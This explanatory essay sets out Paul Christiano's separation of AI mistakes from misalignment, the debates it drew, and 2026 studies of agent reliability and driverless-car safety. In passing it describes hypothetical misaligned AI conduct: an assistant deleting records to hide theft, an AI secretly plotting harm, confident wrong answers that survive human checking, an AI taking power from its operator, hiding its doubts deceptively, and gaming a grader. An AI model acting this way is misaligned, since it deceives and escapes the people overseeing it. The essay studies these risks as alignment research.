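# AI mistakes and AI misalignment: Paul Christiano's separation of competence from intent

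## What did Christiano mean by competence, and where did he place it?

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that act as the people responsible for them intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on the subject at OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, used the word more narrowly. If you ask an AI assistant to clear the old files off a shared drive, it might take "old" to mean anything untouched for a year and delete the tax records you were keeping for an audit. It was trying to help but misunderstood you. A different assistant might know you need the records and delete them because they would show that it has been moving money out of your account. On Christiano's account, only the second assistant is misaligned, even though you lose the same files in both cases.

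In an April 2018 essay, Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property *intent alignment*, a more specific name that helps because many researchers use "alignment" more broadly. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants but may still lack knowledge or ability. More of either would make the assistant better, but not more aligned. Christiano places knowledge and ability under competence, a separate category that covers whatever a system needs to succeed at what it is trying to do, including an understanding of people and the ability to avoid harmful errors.

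Christiano listed four ways in which an aligned assistant can fail:

- It may misread an instruction, or guess wrongly what H wants at that moment.
- It may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect.
- It may know too little about H to see that a side effect is bad. An assistant that cuts down a tree to let in more light knows that the tree will be gone, but perhaps not that H planted it with a grandparent.
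- It may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one.

In all of these cases, a system that was trying to help did harm because it was wrong about something. The accidental construction of an unaligned AI is an unusual case on the list, because one system's failure of competence produces a failure of intent in its successor.

### Apples, oranges and what H wants

Suppose A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H prefers oranges. Philosophers distinguish two readings of the claim that A is trying to do what H wants. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), the claim is about the thing H wants, which is oranges, so it is false because A isn't trying to get oranges. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the claim is that A aims to satisfy the description "what H wants". This is true, because A is buying apples only in the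 mistaken belief that H wants them. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so he counts the apple-buyer as aligned.

Christiano thought the other reading was defensible, but he liked it less because it would bring many more problems into alignment, including moral and psychological errors. He considered these extra problems much less urgent and expected them to need quite different techniques. Readers objected to his remark about urgency, and he wrote in the comments on the essay that he should have left it out, since a definition is a bad way to decide which research matters most. He kept the distinction because he still thought the problems were different in kind, and because people who disagree about their importance can compare them only if they have separate names for them.

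Some of the trouble came from an existing, broader use of the term "AI alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used it for the whole question of how to develop advanced AI so that running it turns out well. Christiano objected that a definition based on good outcomes has no natural boundary. It would even cover research in fundamental physics if the results might stop an AI from causing a disaster in a high-energy experiment.

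An assistant unsure about the fruit can ask, and Christiano's definition also covers the decision whether to ask. An aligned system should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. If it doesn't know when it may interrupt, and so keeps quiet when it should have asked, it has made a mistake, but Christiano would still call it aligned.

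Christiano's classification does not depend on how much damage a system does. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, asked him about an AI that commits a grave moral wrong without recognising it as one, such as running simulations of minds that suffer. Christiano classed this as a moral error by a system that is trying to do what you want. He contrasted it with an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone. The secrecy shows that AI's intent, because it hides the plan knowing that people do not want it. He conceded that an AI could, in principle, kill everyone by mistake while trying to help, and thought that any sensible definition would have to allow for this. He put the work of making a system competent enough to avoid such mistakes under "AI safety", which he used as a broader term than alignment.

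In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano illustrated misalignment with a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. If the system is far more competent than people are, the compromise between the two may be nearly all paperclips. Filan asked how this would be worse than having a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, except that in a world where machines do almost all the thinking, there might be ten bad employees for every human. These employees are good at their work but are working towards the wrong goal, and greater competence only makes them more effective at pursuing it.

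Christiano distinguished intent alignment from the related property of corrigibility. A corrigible system keeps its operators informed and lets them correct it or switch it off. He would call an AI aligned but not corrigible if it pursued H's long-term values very effectively but took power away from H for the time being because it could then expand faster and keep H safer. His intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment, but not the reverse. One argument for the reverse implication is that a system trying to do what H wants will allow correction if it can work out that H wants to be able to correct it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether "what H wants" means H's wishes today or the values H would hold in the long run, which the 2018 definition does not specify.

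Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet most people plainly aren't trying to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even more problematic. A system also needs some competence before the question of intent can arise. For very weak systems, such as an assistant that cannot recognise H or communicate with H, the question of alignment may have no meaning at all. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of a program that reads handwritten digits, which is useful, though it makes little sense to ask whether it is "trying" to help anyone.

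### The tree of 2019

In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) placed the definition within a larger scheme. The work is the transcript of a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. The talk's main slide is a tree of problems with "make AI go well" at the top. He had already posted the slide online in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), where he explained that the highlighted boxes were the ones where he spent most of his time.

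The tree first divides into three branches: making AI competent, making AI aligned, and coping with the impacts of AI, which includes much of what people usually call AI policy or governance. Shah, who summarised the talk for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest he edited, wrote that the competence branch includes "understanding humans well, and most reliability / robustness work". Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, and how bad its failures are, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when inputs or conditions differ from the usual ones. The apple example shows why understanding humans belongs under competence and not alignment: an assistant that knows H better will bring home the right fruit more often, but it was already trying to do so.

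Christiano divided the alignment branch into paying the alignment tax and reducing it. The EA Forum defines this tax as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. Society can pay the tax, for example by convincing important developers to care or through agreements that make it easier for competitors to pay it together. Technical research can reduce it by producing aligned systems that sacrifice less performance. In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah pointed out that the slide attaches the tax to alignment and not to competence. This is probably because developers invest in competence anyway to make their products worth having. The slide also shows no tax for the third branch, coping with AI's impacts, but Shah attributed that to a lack of space and expected this branch to take extra work too.

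Below this point the tree narrows at each level towards Christiano's own research.

| What he divides | Into | Where he worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with the alignment tax | Paying it; reducing it | Reducing it |
| Reducing the tax | Improving algorithms that researchers can already align; making existing algorithms alignable | Making existing algorithms alignable |
| Types of algorithm | Planning; deduction; learning | Learning |
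| Aligned learning | Outer alignment (finding a training objective that rewards aligned behaviour); inner alignment (ensuring that the trained system robustly pursues that objective) | Mainly outer alignment |
| Outer alignment | Learning from a teacher; performing better than the teacher | Performing better than the teacher |
| Going beyond the teacher | Extrapolating from what the system has seen; inferring what people really value; building a better teacher | Building a better teacher |

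His method for building a better teacher is amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI helpers answer those, and the person combines the answers. Researchers then train a stronger system on the results and use it as the helper in the next round.

Robustness is part of competence, but it also appears at the level that separates outer from inner alignment. Suppose a program learns to run mazes in which a red arrow always marks the exit. If the arrow is moved, the program may still run the maze skilfully but head for the arrow instead of the exit. Shah accordingly noted that adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to make a system fail), transparency and verification may still be necessary to keep the alignment itself robust. He and Christiano considered the robustness of a system's capabilities less important. A researcher who works on "robustness" could therefore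 be working in either branch, depending on whether the aim is to make a system's capabilities robust or its alignment.

### Two ways to split the problem

Shah had already named this division the motivation-competence decomposition in a comment on the 2018 essay. Researchers first build an AI system that is trying to do what people want, then make it competent enough to succeed. He contrasted this with an older approach, which he called the definition-optimization decomposition, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then look for a way to obtain it. The older approach comes naturally to anyone who models an AI system as an expected utility maximiser, an agent that scores every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average score. In that model, definition means writing down the right scores, and optimization means building something that achieves high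 scores. Ambitious value learning, the attempt to infer the right scores from what people do and say, is work on the definition.

The two schemes locate the error differently when a system fetches apples for H, who wants oranges. If designers gave the system the objective of fetching apples, they got the definition wrong, and better optimization will only bring more apples. If the system is trying to get whatever H wants and believes that to be apples, its motivation is sound but it lacks knowledge, which it can get by asking. Shah counted this room for interaction in favour of the newer split, since a system that consults its operator along the way doesn't fit easily into the older one.

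Shah had other reasons besides his view that the urgent part of the problem lies in motivation. People already seem to manage the motivation half. He could imagine a person sincerely trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. Under strong optimization, even a slightly wrong definition can also lead to very bad outcomes. This is an instance of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Shah was optimistic, though not certain, that slightly imperfect motivation would do less harm. The field had also worked within the definition-optimization scheme for quite some time, with many negative results and few positive ones.

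He also saw three drawbacks. The motivation-competence split is informal, whereas expected utility has a well-developed mathematical theory. Few researchers had tried to work with the split, so it was unclear whether it would prove useful. He also suspected that many researchers would argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like an expected utility maximiser with goals of its own, so relabelling the parts would not remove the older scheme's problems. Shah did not find that argument compelling, and later published a reply to it.

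## Why did he treat mistakes as less urgent, and does the case hold?

Christiano and Shah both chose to work on the motivation half of AI safety before the competence half. Dividing the problem this way does not settle which half should come first. Their case for starting with motivation has several separate premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

Christiano expected progress in AI to affect the two problems differently. Developers invest in competence anyway, so many harmful mistakes might disappear without special effort from safety researchers, but a system with the wrong aim would get better at pursuing it. He thought there was a good chance that an advanced AI built with the understanding of 2018 would not be trying to do what people want. If it were competent enough, its intentions would probably shape the future, and he saw a significant risk that someone would build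 it before researchers understood the problem better. His case depends on whether mistakes become rarer as capability grows, which researchers would have to measure.

A system that means well can also ask before doing something drastic. The assistant clearing the shared drive could show you a list of files first, or move them to a folder you could recover them from. Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated system to realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do.

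Shah also thought that a system trying to help was much less likely to cause human extinction, though he acknowledged it might do so by building an unaligned successor. Christiano was optimistic partly for a related reason. He believed that a sufficiently corrigible system would help its operators find and correct its faults, and so would tend to become more corrigible over time. Developers would then only need to get the system's motivation close to right, and could correct the remaining errors.

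Finally, Christiano expected the two problems to need quite different techniques. That is a good reason to study them separately, but it doesn't show that either should come first.

### Google DeepMind's version of the choice

Shah made a similar choice seven years later at Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. It distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single agent is at fault.

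Misalignment, in their sense, means that an AI system knowingly "causes harm against the intent of the developer". For example, a system might give confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are wrong. In a mistake, the system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm" without knowing that they will lead to harm the developer did not intend. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might cause a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance.

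Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the paper's scope because a mistake involves no adversary. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk, and they expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they concede that this is partly because they set the bar for severe harm so high. They conclude that mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They still recommend four precautions:

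- making AI systems more capable
- keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes
- using "shields" that verify the safety of an action
- deploying systems in stages.

Much of this argument depends on the comparison with human mistakes. Kaffes gives a reason to doubt that comparison in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, which is that an AI agent's mistakes can happen quietly, quickly and at scale. An agent that edits a database or starts a payment has already changed something in the world, and its owners may not notice for hours or days. Many precautions against human error rely on people working slowly enough for a colleague to step in. Kaffes's examples, money sent to the wrong account and the deletion of important records, fall far short of severe harm, so they do not refute the DeepMind estimate, but they do suggest that precautions designed for people will need some adapting.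 Shields and staged deployment would help, since a shield can stop a bad action before it takes effect and staging limits how many copies of a system can repeat it.

The paper's definitions also leave relatively little in the category of mistakes. Misalignment includes cases where training has taught a model to honestly believe that its developer is wrong and a harmful action is good. Christiano might have called some of these cases moral errors. A mistake must also come from a short sequence of outputs, so an AI that gradually changed what people value over many years would not qualify. It might count as a structural risk, but Shah and colleagues leave those out of scope too.

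### Values, manipulation and high-impact actions

Wei Dai's objection in the comments on Christiano's 2018 essay centered on gradual changes of this kind. Dai agreed that separating motivation from competence could be useful, but thought that some crucial and urgent problems were problems of competence.

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Wei Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. A well-meaning AI might give people power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent entertainments far more addictive than social media. Its search for ways to improve the world might turn up options that appeal to people only because of flaws in their judgement. It might respond to a request for help with a moral question by giving a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai considered the danger of well-motivated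 AI corrupting human values comparable to that of badly motivated AI, and put the probability of each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within 20 "subjective years".

He was also worried about deliberate manipulation. If Alice has an AI that does what she wants, she can use it to manipulate Bob. Bob's AI may be just as loyal to him, but it also has to be competent enough to protect him. Shah was less optimistic about this problem, because the defence probably requires great competence and the system must acquire it quickly. He first said the problem seemed further away, but withdrew that reason when Wei Dai questioned it. He suggested instead that developers need to make aligned systems competitive anyway, because economic pressure will otherwise push people towards unaligned ones. A competitive system, he thought, might be able to protect its user from rivals of similar ability. He acknowledged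 that this would not help much if defence is a lot harder than attack, and said he was confused about the topic and would need to think about it more.

Wei Dai then questioned the premise that a well-meaning system can avoid drastic acts. He asked how it could tell which actions are "high-impact" before it knows what its user values. Even "reversible" depends on values, because nobody can undo every consequence of an action, only the consequences that matter. He gave the example of a negative utilitarian, someone whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, who might conclude that they should spend all their resources on preventing space colonisation. For that person, spending anything on other projects would be an irreversible loss. An AI with little idea of its user's values would have to treat almost any action as potentially drastic.

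Shah replied that the system would not need to understand these terms perfectly. It would only need to recognise actions that a person would find crazy and get approval first, much as most employees have a sense of what to check with a manager. He meant something closer to continuing the status quo than to avoiding every irreversible effect. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, added that a system can have a sensible measure of impact without knowing anyone's true values. His method penalises actions that change how well the system could achieve other goals, and he reported unpublished experiments in which this worked even when those goals were random or simple.

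Wei Dai pointed out that asking can also do harm. He compared the human user to a badly designed AI that is confused about its goals and has passed safety tests only in a narrow range of situations. A much more powerful system cannot safely ask such a person just any question. It has to break a decision into smaller questions the person can handle, then infer what they would say about the whole. If it does this badly, it may corrupt the user or draw the wrong conclusion. Shah proposed giving AI systems new tasks gradually, so that people have time to work out what they want and can deliberate at length about anything that seems particularly important.

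Shah's approach seems workable for actions that look strange from the start, such as shutting down a city's power supply to save money. It offers less protection against changes that look ordinary at every step. For example, few people would expect an assistant to seek special approval before making a video game slightly more absorbing. Shah said he did not know how to handle unprecedented dangers.

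He thought society would have to solve most of these problems through coordination, and was weakly optimistic that it would. Wei Dai asked why the same optimism did not make work on motivation less urgent too, since people could coordinate to delay AI until researchers had solved the motivation problem. Shah answered that stopping AI development means interfering with something already under way, whereas people can agree on rules for future uses before anyone depends on them. Wei Dai asked whether that argument would have seemed just as good before AI development began. This is a strong reply, because people could have agreed on limits then too, but did not.

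### How large was the disagreement over priorities?

Christiano conceded that a definition should not settle priorities, then said he did not think it obvious that alignment should come before the problems Wei Dai had raised. He based his own ranking on rough numbers. He put the chance of AI becoming solidly superhuman within 20 subjective years at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value in those cases. A third of 20% is a little under 7%, or roughly 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment.

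Christiano also sketched an argument for taking the corruption of values seriously. Human values may be very sensitive to their surroundings, so the changes of a single generation could conceivably halve the value of the future. He thought it perhaps 50% likely that AI would speed up such changes far more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent them. But the argument is only sound if several uncertain steps are all true. He also suspected that research was not the main bottleneck, because most people don't care how their values change. Wei Dai drew nearly the opposite conclusion from this indifference. If users don't care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over what happens, and a few designers are easier to persuade than everyone who will use their products.

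They disagreed less in practice than these estimates suggest. Wei Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working on motivation and, as far as he knew, none on the corruption of values. Even if the second risk were ten times smaller, he argued, at least two people should be working on it. Christiano agreed that ten to one was about the right ratio. He said he would be happy to fund such work and promised to be more careful about discouraging it.

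Progress on motivation might also make some of this competence harder to achieve. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* describes an AI whose training leads it to suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on its alignment with humans. It might instead accept uncertainty about ethics in general but not apply it to its own values, which would distort its thinking about the values of AI systems. Or it might realise that it should be less certain and deceptively hide its doubt. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, developers cannot simply get the motivation right first and add philosophical competence later, because the first step may interfere with the second.

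### A hostile simulation and 21 coin flips

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician and AI alignment theorist, argued that a well-meaning system could cause a catastrophe through a careful, sophisticated plan. Her example involves Alpha, an AI trying to help its user, and Beta, a hostile superintelligence. Alpha starts with a prior, the weight it gives to each possible account of the world before it sees any evidence. If the prior is flawed, Alpha may come to believe that it is in a simulation run by Beta. The simulated world can match everything Alpha has seen so far but differ in what happens next, making some drastic action look like exactly what the user needs. Alpha then takes that action in the real world, where it serves Beta's purposes.

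Shah thought this would be quite surprising, especially if developers had trained Alpha to be corrigible. If Alpha could predict that the user would forbid the action, it would be hard to describe Alpha as trying to do what the user wants. Kosoy answered that Alpha might be unable to predict this, because the simulated user would approve. The false belief also weakens the safeguard of asking first, since Alpha may think it already knows the answer.

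Kosoy wanted researchers to state realistic assumptions about the world and then prove a limit on how badly the system can do, judged by the user's own beliefs. The right prior would rule out hypotheses that lead Alpha to act without consulting anyone. Shah objected that her proof would depend on the prior just as much as his approach did. Kosoy accepted that the proof needed a suitable prior, but took this as evidence that good intentions are not enough. Shah did not dispute that, but he doubted that the simulation scenario was likely, partly because the first very advanced systems might never think about simulations. He also saw no reason to rank it above the danger of an AI pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it would do great damage and may take a long time to solve.

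Shah used an example to explain why he might still prefer an imperfect solution. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether it landed heads more often than tails. You can't see the flips, but you can try to build one of two machines. Machine A is easy to build and has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip. Machine B never makes an error, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

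Machine A makes at least one error in about 19% of runs, but an error usually leaves the majority unchanged, so you will be right about 97% of the time if you go by its reports. Machine B has a 50% chance of being ready, in which case you are certain to be right. Otherwise you must guess, with an even chance of being right, so your overall chance is 50% + 25% = 75%. To match machine A, machine B would need about a 93% chance of being ready.

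The example shows that a fallible method can be better than a perfect one that may arrive too late. It gives no evidence that intent alignment resembles machine A, and Shah said he did not mean it as a proper model of the choice. The example also depends on errors being random and mostly harmless. Suppose an adversary like Beta could pick one flip in every run and make machine A misreport it. The machine would then give the wrong answer whenever the true count was 11 to 10, which happens in about 34% of runs. Even with no other errors, it would be right only 66% of the time, worse than machine B.

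The number of chances to fail matters too. If a single misreported flip were fatal, machine A would have about an 81% chance of getting through 21 flips without an error, compared with machine B's 50%. From 69 flips onwards, machine B would be the better choice. Shah's reasoning is therefore most convincing when people can recover from a system's errors, and weaker when a system makes many decisions and a single error could be irreparable.

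### Could more competence add to the danger?

A 2020 adaptation of Christiano's tree raised the opposite worry, that research into making AI competent may contribute more to existential risk than to existential safety, even though good outcomes require competent AI. An AI system below a certain level of ability cannot threaten humanity. A more competent system could do more damage if someone, or the system itself, used its abilities for the wrong end. Most AI research already aims to increase capabilities, so an extra safety researcher would probably add little by joining it.

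This conflicts with the DeepMind paper's first precaution against mistakes, which is to improve AI capabilities. A more capable grid operator is less likely to burn out a transmission line by accident, but it could do more harm if it were misaligned. The danger depends partly on which abilities improve. Christiano wanted AI to become better at diplomacy, philosophy and the design of institutions relative to physical technology, logistics and social manipulation. He thought his research on splitting hard questions into easier ones might help, and Wei Dai suggested using the same method to build an AI that is at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones. This is work on competence, but its commercial value is less obvious, so the argument that developers will do it anyway is less persuasive.

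Greater competence also would not necessarily correct a wrong aim. Suppose training has rewarded a model for high scores rather than for helping people. A better understanding of people would let the model help them more, but if it is aiming for a high score, it can use the same understanding to work out what will impress the grader.

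## Do harmful mistakes become rarer as AI becomes more capable?

Each generation of models completes a larger share of the tasks that researchers set it, so by the usual measure mistakes are becoming rarer, as Christiano's argument would predict. But that share is an average, which can hide large differences in how much people can depend on a system.

Suppose a company tests two AI agents on its customers' requests. The steady agent always handles the same 90% of requests correctly and always fails on the other 10%. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every request. Both are 90% accurate. The company can find out which requests the steady agent fails on and pass those to a person, but it can't do this with the erratic agent, because any request might go wrong. If the same request comes in five times, the erratic agent has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting it right every time.

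### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a measure that distinguishes these agents. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a particular task, the agent's *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² across all tasks. The steady agent scores 1, because p is always either 1 or 0. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that succeeded on half its attempts at every task would score 0.

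The consistency score comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This variance peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the accuracy figure. The score can also fall as a model makes fewer mistakes. If a model that never solved a task starts solving it 80% of the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36.

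Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics, which Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults; changed formats and interfaces; rephrased instructions |
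| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score (the two combined) |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web, run code and handle files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

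Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each instruction, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and altered details such as date formats. They asked each agent to rate its confidence when it finished, and used a language model to look for broken rules.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. But calibration improved noticeably, meaning that recent models' reported confidence more closely matches how often they are right. Recent models also broke the rules on τ-bench much less often, and each company's most capable model complied best. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

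Consistency barely improved. Agents often failed at tasks they had already shown they could solve, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many still failed when someone rephrased the instruction.

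On GAIA, agents also got no better at discrimination, and some of the newest models got worse. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. A well-meaning system needs discrimination if it is to ask before doing something harmful, because it has to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

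The safety score is 1 − (probability of a violation × its expected severity). Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters, as with an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. The score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent handle payments would need to see frequency and severity separately.

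Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability needs no separate attention because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that never fails, since it is consistent by definition, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making benchmarks harder as models improve. Two imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. This is a good reason to measure reliability, but a weaker objection to Christiano's premise, which only requires mistakes to become rarer. The fall in rule violations is some evidence that they do.

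The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and its safety results depend on a language model's judgement. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Using only five runs per task also inflates the scores of erratic agents. The formula would give the agent in the example about 0.71 on average, not 0.64. With 26 tasks, a single task changes the τ-bench result by nearly four percentage points, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that differences of a few points between models may be sampling noise.

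### Stronger agents on repeated tasks

Tests of newer agents are more encouraging for Christiano's premise. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Their software checked the company's records afterwards, so an agent failed if it changed the wrong record or made an extra change, even if its reply to the customer sounded right.

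Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts, but it completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. On the other tasks, it succeeded about 36% of the time. If every attempt at every task had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have completed only about 0.03% of the tasks on all 20 attempts.

Kimi-K3 had a 57.4% success rate but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. Among these three models, the one with the best average was also by far the most consistent. However, in many failed attempts the agent made valid changes to the records and the run ended normally, so a company could easily mistake these failures for successes.

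*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed on all five runs, so a single success can be misleading. On the same 50 tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another. Differences this large suggest that developers can reduce instability, since it does not come from the tasks alone.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Given ample computing power, the newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. But the agents could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one version of the experiment they were told whether each answer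 was correct. This design suits mathematical problems better than tasks such as bank transfers, where the first wrong submission may already have sent the money.

### What time horizons measure

Another way to track capability is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The newer estimate is rough,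 with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The growth in horizons is strong evidence that agents fail less often at tasks of a given length. But it reveals little about rare failures, because an agent with a 12-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks that long. METR (2026) warned in a January note on the measure's limitations that a 50% horizon does not show which tasks people can safely delegate, since some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

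METR cannot yet measure a 99% horizon. It estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tasks if they are independent, so a much smaller test could easily miss its failures. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

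Even the less demanding estimates are uncertain. METR (2026) found in March that reasonable alternative ways of fitting its data could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

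AI agents also perform unevenly at work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for agents working on its own research. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Naam calculated that estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times longer than the length OpenAI saw internally and 41 times longer than Google's.

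Models' judgement has lagged too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is easier to apply where software can check the answer. Wei Dai worries that a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values. Preventing that would take competence at judging arguments, which may not improve along with coding.

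### Waymo's safer average and its odd failures

To find out whether mistakes are becoming rarer outside the laboratory, researchers need to know how much people use a system as well as how many times it fails. Pan, Hong and Xie point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that incident records rarely include the amount of use, so researchers usually cannot turn a count of failures into a rate. Driverless cars are an exception because their operators record the miles they drive.

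Waymo says that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

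Yet California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Six days earlier, three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

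Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't count toward a crash rate, although driving into a closed work zone could hurt someone. A system can have an excellent average safety record and still have a particular weakness after an attempt to fix it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles recorded by earlier versions are an imperfect guide to the current version's safety.

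### Fewer errors per task, more errors in total

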